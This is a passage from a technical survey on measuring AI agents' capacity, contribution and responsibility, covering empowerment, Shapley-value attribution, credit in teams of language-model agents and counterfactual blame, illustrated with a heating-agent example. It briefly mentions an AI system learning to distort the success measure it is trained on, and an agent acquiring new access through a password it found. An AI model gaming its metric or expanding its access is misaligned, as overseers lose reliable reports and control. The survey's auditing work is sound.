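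A bigger difficulty is that someone has to supply the list of goals and a model of how the person would pursue each one, neither of which is needed to compute capacity. Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient but inaccurate set of goals or model of human behavior could lead to wishful thinking.

### From reaching goals to capacity

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that the two measures are connected, but only in one direction. They consider a person who has one of N equally likely goals and an AI assistant that affects what the person's actions do. Over a fixed period,

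attainment floor ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment.

Goal revelation is the number of bits an observer would learn about the person's goal by watching what happens. Directed information is the amount of information that flows from the person's actual actions to what happens. Empowerment, here in its closed-loop version, is the most that could flow from any actions.

The last two inequalities are easier to explain. The goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, so events can't carry more information about the goal than about the actions. The person's actual behavior is one of the policies over which empowerment takes the maximum, so the information it puts into events can't exceed that maximum.

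The attainment floor is the smallest goal revelation consistent with a given individual power. Suppose an observer always guesses that the person wanted whatever goal came about. No two goals can come about together in this part of the argument, so the guess is right at least as often as people succeed, and its error rate is at most e = 1 − 2^I / N. A standard result called Fano's inequality turns this into

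floor = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1),

where h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. If e is worse than random guessing, the floor is 0. With two goals that the person reaches 90% of the time, and ζ = 1, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also allow, e is 0.1 and the floor is 0.53 bits.

The heating agent can take the person's place in this chain. The compensating agent always has the same goal, so there is nothing to reveal, and its floor and goal revelation are both 0. Its directed information is also 0, because the weather determines every action. Only its empowerment is positive, at 1.58 bits an hour. According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, this pattern is typical of competent agents, because once such an agent has a goal, it leaves nothing in its actions to chance, whereas reaching full capacity requires acting at random.

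None of the inequalities holds in reverse, and two small examples show how badly that can turn out for the person. In the first, the person stands in a hub that has doors to four rooms and a board of seven switches. Each goal is to be in a particular room, and flipping a switch changes only its position. The person has three moves, and the assistant can make either the switches or the doors work.

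With working switches, the person can either flip one of the seven switches or wait at each move. These eight distinguishable options allow 8³ = 512 courses of events over three moves, or 9 bits of empowerment. With working doors, the person can enter any of the four rooms at the first, second or third move, or not at all, which allows 13 courses of events, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximizes the person's empowerment will therefore lock all the doors and leave the person only the switches, unable to reach any goal. The gap grows without limit as switches or moves are added.

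The switches example shows that capacity alone can't determine what belongs on the list of goals. A defender of empowerment could reply that somebody might care about the switches, but then the list should include them.

The second example, on goal revelation, is an interface that serves two goals. Each request succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise ends in a failure that looks the same for both goals. Observing the result gives 0.9 bits of information about the goal, because only the failures leave any doubt. If somebody swaps the wires, so that each request produces the result meant for the other, observing the result still gives 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they asked for. The same would happen in the building if an installer connected the heating button to the cooling. Empowerment cannot detect such a fault, and neither can any other measure that ignores which result belongs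 to which goal.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures when nobody had designed a trap. They simulated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each. In every state, the person had eight actions with random chances of leading to five outcomes, and each outcome was a possible goal. The inequalities held in all 50,000 states. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274.

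They then compared which of an environment's 50 states each measure ranked first. Empowerment and goal revelation agreed in 57.8% of environments, and goal revelation and the floor agreed in 41.8%. Chance would give 2%, so the measures clearly have a lot in common. Most disagreements were small, and the state with the highest floor was on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. But the test made agreement more likely because it had no useless switches or crossed wires. In a real system that has both, an auditor shouldn't expect one measure to stand in for another.

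### A floor that user logs can supply

Individual power depends on what would happen if people pursued goals they may not have, and logs don't contain that. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive a second lower limit on goal revelation, which they call the satisfaction floor. It needs only two numbers from the logs of a deployed system. P is the share of sessions in which users got what they wanted. K is the average number of listed goals that a session satisfied, whether or not the user wanted them, so K/N is the success rate to expect by chance. The floor is

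P log₂ [P / (K/N)] + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P) / (1 − K/N)].

This version allows goals to overlap. Suppose a service has eight possible goals, users succeed in 80% of sessions, and an average session satisfies 1.2 goals. The chance rate is then 1.2/8, or 15%, and the floor is 1.51 bits out of a possible 3. If an update lowers the success rate to 50% while the chance rate stays the same, the floor drops to 0.49 bits.

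The formula measures how far P is from the chance rate in either direction. If users never got what they wanted, the floor in this example would be 0.23 bits, while pure luck would give zero. An auditor therefore has to check that P is above the chance rate, and should report P along with the floor.

Someone also has to find out what each user wanted, which is often the hardest part. The formula assumes that users hold all the listed goals equally often. If users stopped asking for things the system refused, the success rate would rise even though they had lost options, so an auditor should also watch which requests disappear. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against training a system on the floor, because the system could learn to distort the measurement.

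### Capacity in an audit

If an agent has no capacity over a variable, no policy it could adopt would do harm through that variable. Above zero, the number of bits is a poor guide to how much harm is possible. A player that can choose any of 1,000 songs has about 10 bits of capacity, while a switch that cuts off a hospital's oxygen has 1. The outcomes the agent could bring about limit the harm, so the auditor should report them alongside the number of bits. In the building, they range from 18 to 22 degrees, and if nobody would suffer at either extreme, even a malicious agent could do no harm with this heating.

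Such a limit applies only to the actions and the period the auditor considered. In a building that lost no heat, an agent that heated for 24 hours could add 24 degrees. An auditor who listed the shop agent's commands before it found the password would have missed everything the login made possible. If an agent can acquire new access, the list needs to include the steps by which it might do so.

Capacity doesn't depend on the policy, so it provides no evidence of what the agent is trying to do. Retraining the heating agent wouldn't change its capacity of 1.58 bits, but disconnecting the cooling would reduce it to 1 bit.

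## Dividing an outcome into shares: variance and Shapley values

Capacity describes what an agent could do. To find out how much of last year's temperature swings were due to the heating agent, a building owner has to divide the swings that occurred into shares.

The random agent is the easiest case. Its coin flips are independent of the weather and the temperature is the sum of the two, so the variances add up:

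Var(Y) = Var(A) + Var(D) = 1 + 1 = 2.

Half of the variance comes from the agent and half from the weather. The variance would fall by 1 if either the agent stopped or the weather turned calm. Other measures of spread, such as the standard deviation, don't divide this way. The standard deviation is 1.41 degrees, and removing either source lowers it to 1. Each source would then account for 0.41 degrees, and the remaining 0.59 would belong to neither.

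When the agent responds to the weather, the formula has another term, the covariance, which measures how far two variables move together:

Var(Y) = Var(A) + Var(D) + 2 Cov(A, D).

For the compensating agent this is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The −2 arises because the action varies with the weather, so dividing it between them requires a choice.

### When causes interact

A split is even harder to justify when the effect of one cause depends on another. Suppose the building has a heat exchanger with two settings. One passes the weather's push on to the rooms (A = +1) and the other reverses it (A = −1), so that

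Y = A × D.

If the agent picks the setting by coin flip, the temperature is always one degree too high or too low, and its variance is 1. As with the two stairway switches, neither cause by itself helps to predict the outcome, but changing either one always changes it. Analysis of variance, the standard technique, gives each cause the variance it explains by itself and assigns the rest to their interaction. Here the agent and the weather each get 0, and the interaction gets 1.

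Lewontin argued in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974) that such cases have no correct division. If two men lay bricks for a wall, we can measure each man's share by counting his bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. The philosopher Elliott Sober defended a similar view in 1988.

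Lewontin was writing about genes and environments, but the same problems arise with agents and weather. An analysis of variance describes only the mix of conditions in which someone collected the data:

| Conditions | Agent | Weather | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both settings and both kinds of weather equally common | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cold weather in 90% of hours | 0.64 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Same setting in 90% of hours | 0 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

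The heat exchanger is the same in every row. In a cold month the setting nearly determines the temperature, so the agent's share rises from 0% to 64%, even though the agent still flips the same coin.

A share also doesn't predict what would happen if its source disappeared. If the agent randomly opens and closes the vent that doubles the weather's effect, the variance averages 2.5. Leaving the vent open removes that source of variation but raises the variance to 4. Lewontin also points out that a trait can be entirely heritable in a population and still change when the environment does. Similarly, the weather accounts for all the variance in the idle agent's building, but the agent could remove that variance by compensating for the weather.

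Lewontin makes an exception for causes whose effects add up, because heating then has the same effect in any weather. Even then, the percentages depend on the conditions, as when tripling the weather's push cut the random agent's share from a half to a tenth. Additivity may also be uncommon. Lewontin cites data on fruit fly larvae with different chromosomes, whose survival ranking often changed across three temperatures. Finding no significant interaction doesn't show that there is none, since detecting interactions usually takes much more data than detecting the separate effects.

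Northcott extends the critique and concludes that analysis of variance is poorly suited to measuring the strength of causes. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's own examples blur the difference between an effect and a measurable factor. The distinction also matters in an audit, because an auditor who knows that the agent accounts for half of the variance still doesn't know whether to change its model, its prompt or its thermometer.

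### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley's rule from 1953 for dividing the gains of a group gives an answer even when causes interact. The analyst first specifies v(S), the total that each combination S of contributors would produce without the others. The contributors then join one at a time, and each gets the change in the total that occurs when it joins. Its Shapley value is the average of these changes over all orders of joining:

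φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here n is the number of contributors, and the sum runs over every combination S that leaves out contributor i. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

For the heat exchanger, let v(S) be the variance that the members of S explain. In either order, the first member to join adds 0 and the second adds 1, so the agent and the weather each have a Shapley value of ½.

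The rule satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total.
- Symmetry: contributors that add the same amount to every combination get the same share.
- Dummy: a contributor that never changes the total gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the total is the sum of two others, each share is the sum of the shares in those two.

No other rule satisfies all four conditions, so a defender of shares can reply to Lewontin that there is exactly one fair division. If neither man can build any of the wall alone, each deserves half the credit, regardless of the volumes of bricks and mortar.

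This is a good reply for someone who has to split a payment, because they need a rule both men could accept, but it is less convincing as an account of causes. The equal split of the heat exchanger's variance comes from the symmetry axiom and doesn't help predict what would happen if anyone changed the setting or the weather.

The division also depends on how the analyst lists the contributors. Suppose the temperature is the product of the agent's setting, the sun and the wind, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Shapley values give each a third of the variance. If the analyst treats sun and wind together as "the weather", the agent's share rises to a half.

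### Two answers for the compensating agent

To divide the variance in the original building between the agent and the weather, the analyst needs to know the variance with neither present, with only the agent, with only the weather, and with both. The analyst can remove the weather by holding D at 0 and remove the agent by letting it idle. It is less clear what the agent does when it is present without the weather.

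If the compensating agent is allowed to react, it sees that the weather is calm and does nothing, so the variance is 0. If it instead replays the actions from its log, it heats and cools a building that needs neither, and the variance is 1. In either case, the variance is 0 without the agent or the weather, 1 with the weather alone and 0 with both.

If the agent reacts, its share is ½ × [(0 − 0) + (0 − 1)] = −0.5 and the weather's is ½ × [(1 − 0) + (0 − 0)] = +0.5. If the analyst replays the log, the agent's share is ½ × [(1 − 0) + (0 − 1)] = 0, and the weather's is also 0. The table also includes the faulty agent that heats in warm hours and cools in cold ones.

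| Agent | Total variance | Agent's and weather's shares if the agent reacts | Agent's and weather's shares if the log is replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Random | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Compensating | 0 | −0.5 and +0.5 | 0 and 0 |
| Faulty | 4 | 1.5 and 2.5 | 2 and 2 |

The two methods agree for the idle and random agents, which ignore the weather, but disagree for the agents that respond to it. The axioms can't be used to choose between the methods, because they apply only after somebody has chosen v. Replaying the log is easier, but letting the agent react is better for a question about control, because replaying breaks the connection between weather and action, and the compensating agent contributes only through that connection.

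That method gives the compensating agent the only negative share in the table, and the sign is correct because this agent reduces the variance. But the agent reduces it by 1, and its share is only half of that. The weather gets the other half, because there would be no variance to reduce if the weather were always calm. The baseline matters here too. If a random agent replaced the absent one, the compensating agent's share would be −1.5.

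### Counting only what each part adds

Another approach traces all variation back to independent sources, so it doesn't have to divide the covariance. Suppose train A runs late, train B waits for it, and train C waits for B. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* separates the delay that B adds, called B's intrinsic contribution, from the delay that B inherits from A.

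The calculation starts by writing every variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term of its own, which covers whatever those causes don't determine. The analyst substitutes these equations into each other until the target variable depends only on noise terms. These are independent of one another, and the analyst uses Shapley values to divide the target's variance among them, with

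v(S) = Var(Y) − Var(Y | noise terms in S),

where the last term is the average variance that remains for someone who knows the noise terms in S.

Suppose the compensating agent makes a small error, so that A = −D + E, where E is randomly +0.1 or −0.1 degrees. The weather cancels out and Y = E, so the agent accounts for all of the remaining variance, 0.01, and the weather for none. If the equipment instead offsets exactly 90 per cent of each push from the weather, then Y = 0.1D and the weather accounts for all of the variance. In both cases, the temperature is equally likely to be 0.1 degrees too high or too low.

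| Agent | Temperature minus 20 | Agent's intrinsic contribution | Weather's intrinsic contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | D + A | 1 | 1 |
| Compensating, with random error | E | 0.01 | 0 |
| Compensating for 90% of each push | 0.1D | 0 | 0.01 |
| Faulty | 2D | 0 | 4 |

The variance would be a hundred times as large without the imprecise agent, but someone told that this agent was responsible for 100% of the variance would probably want to replace it. The faulty agent quadruples the variance, yet its share is zero because it adds no randomness of its own. The measure takes each policy as given and identifies the source of the fluctuations. An engineer can use it to decide whether to look for noise in the agent's equipment or for a disturbance that the agent fails to correct, but not to judge whether the policy is good.

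The paper defends this narrow meaning with an example of three authors who write a document in turn. The last author adds one section but could have corrected the other two. This author's contribution is only the last section, although the author could have influenced the whole document. Similarly, a driver who transports a bank's money could steal it, but few people would list the driver among the factors behind the bank's revenue unless thefts happened fairly often.

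An experimenter can measure intrinsic contributions without access to the noise. After observing the weather, the experimenter sets the action to what the policy would produce given that weather and a fresh random error, then records how the temperature depends on that error. This preserves all the usual relations between the variables, whereas setting the action regardless of the weather would break them.

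Data alone don't determine the result. If the log from the heat exchanger doesn't record the weather, it looks the same as a log from a building where the setting does nothing and the temperature varies by itself. Yet the agent's intrinsic contribution is ½ bit in the first building and 0 in the second. The result also depends on how far back the model goes. The variance from a manager's day-and-night schedule is credited to the manager only if the model includes the schedule.

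### Skill and luck

Courts in the United States have had to consider whether poker is mainly a game of chance, since its legality can depend on the answer. Cloud and Laber (2020), in *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games*, treat chance as an additional player who deals the cards. They then measure how much the average outcome varies with any one player's choices:

Var(Y) = Var[E(Y | choices)] + E[Var(Y | choices)].

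The first term is the variance attributable to that player, and the second is the rest of the variance. "Choices" means a complete plan, with an action for every situation the player might face.

They applied this to about 150,000 hands that people and a testing algorithm played against DeepStack, a poker program. Self-identified professionals played 45,000 of them. A neural network estimated each player's expected profit from the cards. For most players, chance accounted for between 0% and 2% of the variance in profit per hand. The estimate for one player was 48.5%, but that player played only 76 hands.

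The other 98% of the variance in poker can't all be credited to skill, because it includes the players' own random choices and the interactions between chance and what the players do. Cloud and Laber illustrate such an interaction with a game of rock, paper, scissors against a machine that chooses at random. If the player also chooses at random, the average result is a draw whatever the machine picks, so the variance attributable to chance is 0. As with the heat exchanger, the machine's choice matters only in combination with the player's. Cloud and Laber suggest that a chance component above half would be enough to call a game predominantly one of chance, but a small component doesn't show that a game is predominantly one of skill.

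The imprecise compensating agent's intrinsic contribution is all of the remaining variance, but this formula would give the agent only half and leave the other half unassigned. This is because the agent's plan contains separate errors for warm and cold hours, and each error matters only if that kind of weather arrives.

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, divide the result of a single run instead of a variance. An agent's return is the total reward it collects. Apart from a discount for delayed rewards, their equation is

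return = average return + Σ advantage of each action + Σ advantage of each move by nature.

The advantage of an action is the expected return after the action minus the expected return before it. Nature is an imaginary player who makes all the random moves in the environment, and the advantages of its moves are the agent's luck. Choosing the winning numbers in a fair lottery counts as luck because every choice has the same expected return before the draw.

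In the building, suppose the reward is −Y², so an hour scores 0 at 20 degrees, −1 if the temperature is one degree off, and −4 if it is two degrees off. The random agent averages −2. If the weather comes first, the coin determines whether the hour scores 0 or −4, and the equation counts the result of that coin flip as a skill of +2 or −2. If the coin is flipped first, the weather determines the score, and the equation counts the same +2 or −2 as luck, even though the temperatures are the same.

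The compensating agent has no skill when measured against its own average, because it always takes the same action in the same weather. But the equation also holds when the actions come from one policy and the averages from another. The compensating agent has a skill of +1 in every hour when measured against an idle agent, and +2 against a random agent. These values equal the reductions in variance from the comparison of baselines. An auditor should therefore measure skill against a stated baseline policy rather than the agent's own average.

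The probabilities of nature's moves are usually unknown, so Pan and Schölkopf estimate them with a neural network that sorts changes in the environment into a limited number of moves.

When several agents act in turn, an action also affects the outcome through what the other agents do next. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) splits an action's effect in a recorded run into a part that passes through later agents' actions and a part that passes through the environment. It uses Shapley values to divide the first part among the agents, and intrinsic contributions to divide the second.

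### Teams of language-model agents

When several language models work as a team, shares can help people decide which of them to improve or remove. In *Agents That Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the answer depends on the method used to compute the shares. Their teams had four or five specialized agents, and some also had an orchestrator, which assigns the subtasks and writes the final answer. The teams used GPT-5.4 and worked on four sets of tasks: crafting objects in a Minecraft-like game (PlanCraft), office work (WorkBench), research in a fixed collection of documents (BrowseComp-Plus) and competitive programming (LiveCodeBench). The researchers used 100 tasks from each set to compute the shares and ran every version of a team three times.

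They compared four ways of changing an agent: removing it, asking a language model to judge what would have happened without it, replacing its model with GPT-OSS-120B, and giving it an improved prompt. For each, they computed the agents' shares of the team's success.

Removal and replacement differ in how evenly they divide credit among agents. On PlanCraft, Lu and colleagues measured this evenness on a scale from 0, where one agent gets all the credit, to 1, where every agent gets the same amount. In teams with an orchestrator, removal scored about 0.6 and replacement 0.8 to 0.9. A team can't work without its orchestrator, so removal concentrates credit there, even if a cheaper model could do the job just as well. Where agents communicated as equals, removal scored higher, at 0.71 against 0.47 for replacement.

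The choice of change also affects which agents seem most worth improving. When the researchers used shares based on removal to pick one agent for an improved prompt, teams succeeded on 44.2% of tasks on average, compared with 49.1% when they used shares based on the improved prompts themselves. An agent can have a large share based on removal because the team needs it, but it may already be doing its job as well as it can.

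Asking a language model to imagine an agent's absence takes the least computation of any method, but it is also the least reliable. On PlanCraft, the model judges' predictions disagreed with the results of actually removing the agent in 30% to 52% of cases. In most of these errors, the judge predicted success but the team failed. GPT-5.4 was no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini, and standard techniques for improving judges didn't consistently help. Running the system without the agent is a more reliable way for an auditor to find out what happens in its absence.

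The number of combinations to run doubles with each added agent, from 32 for five agents to 1,024 for ten. Leave-one-out needs far fewer runs because it only compares the full team with the team missing each agent in turn. Lu and colleagues found that it identified bottlenecks about as well as methods that try many combinations, while using 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.66 to 0.82 with Shapley rankings, depending on the type of change.

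Leave-one-out works badly when agents can replace each other. On WorkBench, two agents had the same role, so removing either one changed little, and the correlation with Shapley rankings fell to between 0.10 and 0.50. The three controllers that always send a boiler the same command would each get a leave-one-out score of 0, while the Shapley value would give each a third of the credit. Leave-one-out fails the efficiency axiom because its scores needn't add up to the total.

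Some agents make their team perform worse. On WorkBench, one agent was chosen because its score indicated that removing it should help the team most. Removing it raised success by 3.5 percentage points and reduced token use by 26.5%.

Lu and colleagues also examined MDTeamGPT, a team of agents that gives medical consultations. They replaced GPT-5-mini with Qwen 3.5 in each agent in turn, and scored the team on both diagnosis and medical ethics. The ranking of agents by their contribution to accuracy was almost the reverse of the ranking for ethics. Replacing the model in three of the agents raised the ethics score by 4 percentage points without lowering accuracy, whereas removing three agents lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points. Measuring shares only for accuracy would have given no reason to replace those models.

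*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) estimates shares from a single run. It uses a language model to trace each scored statement in the final answer back through the conversation, then works out which sets of agents were sufficient to produce the statement and calculates Shapley values from those sets. Suppose agent B finds the key evidence, C rephrases it, and E writes the answer from B's original version. B and E were sufficient to produce the answer, so they get half each and C gets nothing.

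In a medical question-answering team of three agents, this method used 85.7% fewer calls to the language model than running every combination, and its rankings had a correlation of 0.814 with the exhaustive ones. Jiang and colleagues don't claim there is a single correct way to trace the statements, though different tracing models gave similar shares in their tests. They also found that some agents contributed little to the text but did a lot of damage when they failed. An agent that checks for dangerous advice and rarely finds any would presumably be one of these, so an auditor shouldn't use this method to decide which agents are safe to remove.

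For very large groups, *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) gradually moves all agents' recorded characteristics together from a baseline to their actual values, instead of using separate combinations of agents. It adds up how much each agent's change affects the total along the way. This version of the Shapley value, called Aumann–Shapley, satisfies all four axioms and takes less than ten milliseconds to compute for a million agents.

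The researchers applied it to 1,671,587 users of the social network Bluesky, using a formula for how much attention a topic gets based on users' followers, posts and replies. The 10% of users with the most followers had 24% of the total for one topic. In samples of 100 taken from the most visible users, as a small study might do, users with enough followers to be in that 10% had 48%. Random samples of 100 avoided this exaggeration, but on most topics they understated the share of the top 1%. The researchers state that these are shares of a formula and not evidence of what would happen if some users left.

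### What to report with a share

In the building, the compensating agent's share of the variance was −0.5, 0 or −1.5, depending on how the analyst defined its absence. A usable report therefore has to specify the target variable, the measure of its total, the contributors, what replaces each contributor when it is absent, and whether the others can react. It should also describe the conditions during the measurement, since a cold month alone raised the agent's share of the heat exchanger's variance from 0 to 64%. If the method leaves some variation unassigned, the report should include that amount.

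Percentages are especially misleading for good controllers because the total is small. If the imprecise compensating agent reacts to calm weather, its share is −0.49 and the weather's is +0.5, out of a total of 0.01, which gives percentages of −4,900% and +5,000%. It is better to report shares in the units of the total, and better still to publish v for every combination the analyst ran. For one agent and the weather, that is only four numbers, and a reader can use them to check the shares or divide the total another way.

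Dividing an outcome into shares is often unnecessary. Someone deciding whether to keep the compensating agent wants to know what would happen without it, and the leave-one-out difference shows that the variance would rise from 0 to 1.

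## Attributing a single event

The measures so far summarize many hours, but an investigator often has only one event to explain. Suppose that in one cold hour the weather lowers the temperature by a degree, the compensating agent fails to respond, and a tenant complains that the building was at 19 degrees. The investigator wants to know whether the agent caused the low temperature.

An action's average effect isn't enough to determine how much it contributed to a single event. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) discusses a farmer, Joe, whose insecticide raises a neighbor's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs $300 in pain and lost work, so the spraying costs each neighbor $30 on average. Then a neighbor named Glenn catches a cold. Of every 30 people who catch one after the spraying, 20 would have caught it anyway. The probability that the spraying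 caused Glenn's cold is therefore 1/3, and the expected damage to him is $100. This is higher than $30 because the average includes neighbors who stayed healthy, and Glenn is known to have caught a cold.

### Replaying the hour

A counterfactual uses this kind of evidence. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, follow the standard method, which has three steps. In the building they look like this:

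1. Infer the noise, meaning everything the agent didn't determine. The temperature was one degree too low and the agent did nothing, so D = Y − A = −1 − 0 = −1.
2. Change the action. Set A to +1, so that the agent heats.
3. Replay the hour with the same noise. Now Y = −1 + 1 = 0.

The building would have been at 20 degrees if the agent had not failed, so the failure caused the difference in temperature. An experiment in other hours couldn't show this, because the weather would be different each hour.

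The record doesn't always determine the noise. If the log contained only an alarm that the temperature was wrong, the hour could have been cold or warm, and the chance that heating would have helped would be 1/2. In larger problems, an analyst draws many sets of noise that fit the record, replays the event with each set and averages the results. Triantafyllou and colleagues use 100 draws per action.

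### Can doing nothing be a cause?

By the same replay, the caretaker, who could have turned on the heating by hand, would also be a cause, and so would every tenant who owns an electric heater. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, illustrates this problem with a hospital that has 100 doctors. A patient stays ill because the doctor assigned to him forgets to give him his medicine. Any of the other 99 could have given it to him, but few people would say that they caused him to stay ill.

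Halpern solves this by considering only alternatives that are at least as normal as what happened. Doctors normally treat their own patients and not other doctors' patients, so only the assigned doctor's omission counts as a cause. The compensating agent normally heats in cold hours, so its failure to do so caused the low temperature, while the tenants' failure to switch on their heaters did not.

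The idle agent is a harder case because the answer depends on what "normal" means. Its inaction is normal and causes nothing if "normal" means frequent, but is a cause in every cold hour if "normal" means what the agent was installed to do. Halpern accepts both kinds of norm and admits that an analyst could dismiss any causal claim by choosing a convenient one. An investigator should therefore settle on the norm before examining the event, and the agent's written specification is a sensible choice.

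### Degrees of responsibility

Suppose a circuit breaker had also tripped in the cold hour, so that the heating would have stayed off even if the agent had asked for it. Either the tripped breaker or the agent's failure to ask would then have been enough on its own to leave the building cold. Under the usual legal test, an act is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it, so neither counts as a cause.

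Chockler and Halpern avoid this result by allowing other things to change first. An action is a cause if the outcome would depend on it after some permitted set of changes. If k is the smallest number of changes that achieves this, the action's degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1).

An action that isn't a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. The main example is an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch sides before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every vote in the majority is already decisive, so those six voters each have a degree of 1, and the five on the losing side have a degree of 0.

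| Case | Changes needed (k) | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voter in a 6–5 vote | 0 | 1 |
| Voter in an 11–0 vote | 5 | 1/6 |
| Agent fails to heat | 0 | 1 |
| Agent fails to heat and the breaker has tripped | 1 | 1/2 |
| One of three controllers sending a boiler the same command | 1 | 1/2 |

The boiler follows the majority of its three controllers, so switching one of them makes each of the other two decisive. A degree measures how close an action came to being decisive. Degrees are not shares of a total, since those of the three controllers add up to 1.5 and those of the six majority voters in the close election add up to 6. Chockler and Halpern point out that engineers can use the degrees to look for weak points, because a component with a degree of 1 has no backup.

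The definition also helps with the backup controller that would have cooled the building if the agent hadn't. The backup did nothing in the actual hour. If the analyst holds it at "did nothing" and removes the agent's cooling, the building gets too warm, so the agent's degree is 1. If the analyst rules out a backup that fails to respond, they must first suppose that somebody had switched it off, which lowers the degree to 1/2. Both results require a separate variable in the model for whether the backup acted.

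The degree of responsibility does not depend on what the agent knew. Chockler and Halpern define blame as the average degree of responsibility over the situations the agent considered possible beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one rifle has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If the heating agent had lost its weather reading and done nothing, its degree of blame for the building being too cold would be 1/2.

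*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) bases its degree of responsibility on causal strength instead. In the simplest version, this is how much choosing one action over another changes the probability of the outcome. For the agent without a weather reading, the result is again 1/2, because the building is too cold half the time if the agent does nothing and never if the agent heats it.

### What critics object to

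Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their degree of responsibility misses some distinctions. The only voter in a 1–0 election and a majority voter in a 100–99 election both have a degree of 1, although the second might reasonably feel less responsible. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. Halpern later called the definition naive and considered letting the degree fall faster, as 1/2^k, or counting how many different changes would make an action decisive. Chockler (2016) writes in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the original measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility. Halpern cites later work suggesting that people also consider how many ways an action could have become decisive.

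Courts don't always reduce responsibility when there are several causes. If two people's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment and either rock alone would have broken it, each thrower has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. But under a standard principle of American tort law, the bottle's owner could recover the full $100 from one thrower if the other had no money.

In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) object to the underlying definition of a cause. Suppose two assassins, unaware of each other, shoot the same person at the same time. If one bullet arrives first, only that assassin counts as a cause under that definition, yet most people would hold both responsible. Baier and colleagues instead ask which groups could have prevented the outcome by acting differently, and divide responsibility using Shapley values. Neither assassin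 could have prevented the death alone, but both together could, so each gets half the responsibility.

For systems with several agents, the most serious objection is that people and programs react to one another. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) gives the example of a bodyguard who puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin will poison the coffee only if the antidote is already there, so the assassin adds poison, and the victim survives. If the analyst holds the poison fixed, the antidote counts as a cause of the survival, even though there would have been no poison without it. In simulations of a card game, correcting for this and a related problem changed the players' degrees of responsibility. The maximum total change ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on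 the attribution method.

The same paper warns that an agent shouldn't be able to lower its degree by making more mistakes. Suppose the heating agent failed to heat and also left a vent open, and either mistake alone would have made the building cold. Each mistake would have a degree of 1/2, whereas either one alone would have a degree of 1. An auditor using the measure should therefore count all of an agent's actions together.

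### Effects that pass through other agents

Even a correct replay can fail to show the effect of an agent's failure if someone else reacts to it. Suppose the building keeps its heat and the hour after the agent's failure is also cold. The agent is offline in that second hour, but a caretaker heats the building by one degree if the thermometer reads below 20. The building starts the second hour at 19 degrees and ends it at 19, because the caretaker's heating offsets the cold. If the agent had done its job in the first hour, the building would have started the second at 20, the caretaker would have done nothing, and the weather would still have brought it down to 19.

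| Agent in the first hour | Caretaker in the second hour | Final temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing, as recorded | Heats, as recorded | 19 |
| Does nothing, as recorded | Does nothing, as if the agent had heated | 18 |
| Heats | Does nothing, in response | 19 |

The total effect of heating on the final temperature, found by comparing the top and bottom rows, is 0. The middle row is a hybrid that couldn't occur naturally, but it separates two effects. Changing only the caretaker's behavior, from the top row to the middle, lowers the temperature by one degree, and changing only the heat stored in the building, from the middle row to the bottom, raises it by one degree. The agent's failure did no lasting harm only because the caretaker made up for it.

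*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* applies this approach to longer sequences of decisions. Its main example is a simulated patient with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In each round, an AI system recommends one of eight treatments, and a clinician accepts or overrides it. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or goes home earlier.

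In one failed run, the clinician accepted a treatment at step 10 that included mechanical ventilation. The researchers replayed the run with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, in place of the ventilation. Treatment then succeeded in about 82% of replays, so the total counterfactual effect was 0.82.

In the hybrid replay, the patient still received ventilation, but the clinician and the AI then acted as they would have after vasopressors. The chance of success was 0.374. This is the total agent-specific effect, the part of the effect that passes through the two decision-makers' later actions, and it makes up 45.6% of the whole. The remaining 0.446, or 54.4%, passes through the patient's condition.

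The general theorem is

total effect = agent-specific effect − reverse state-specific effect.

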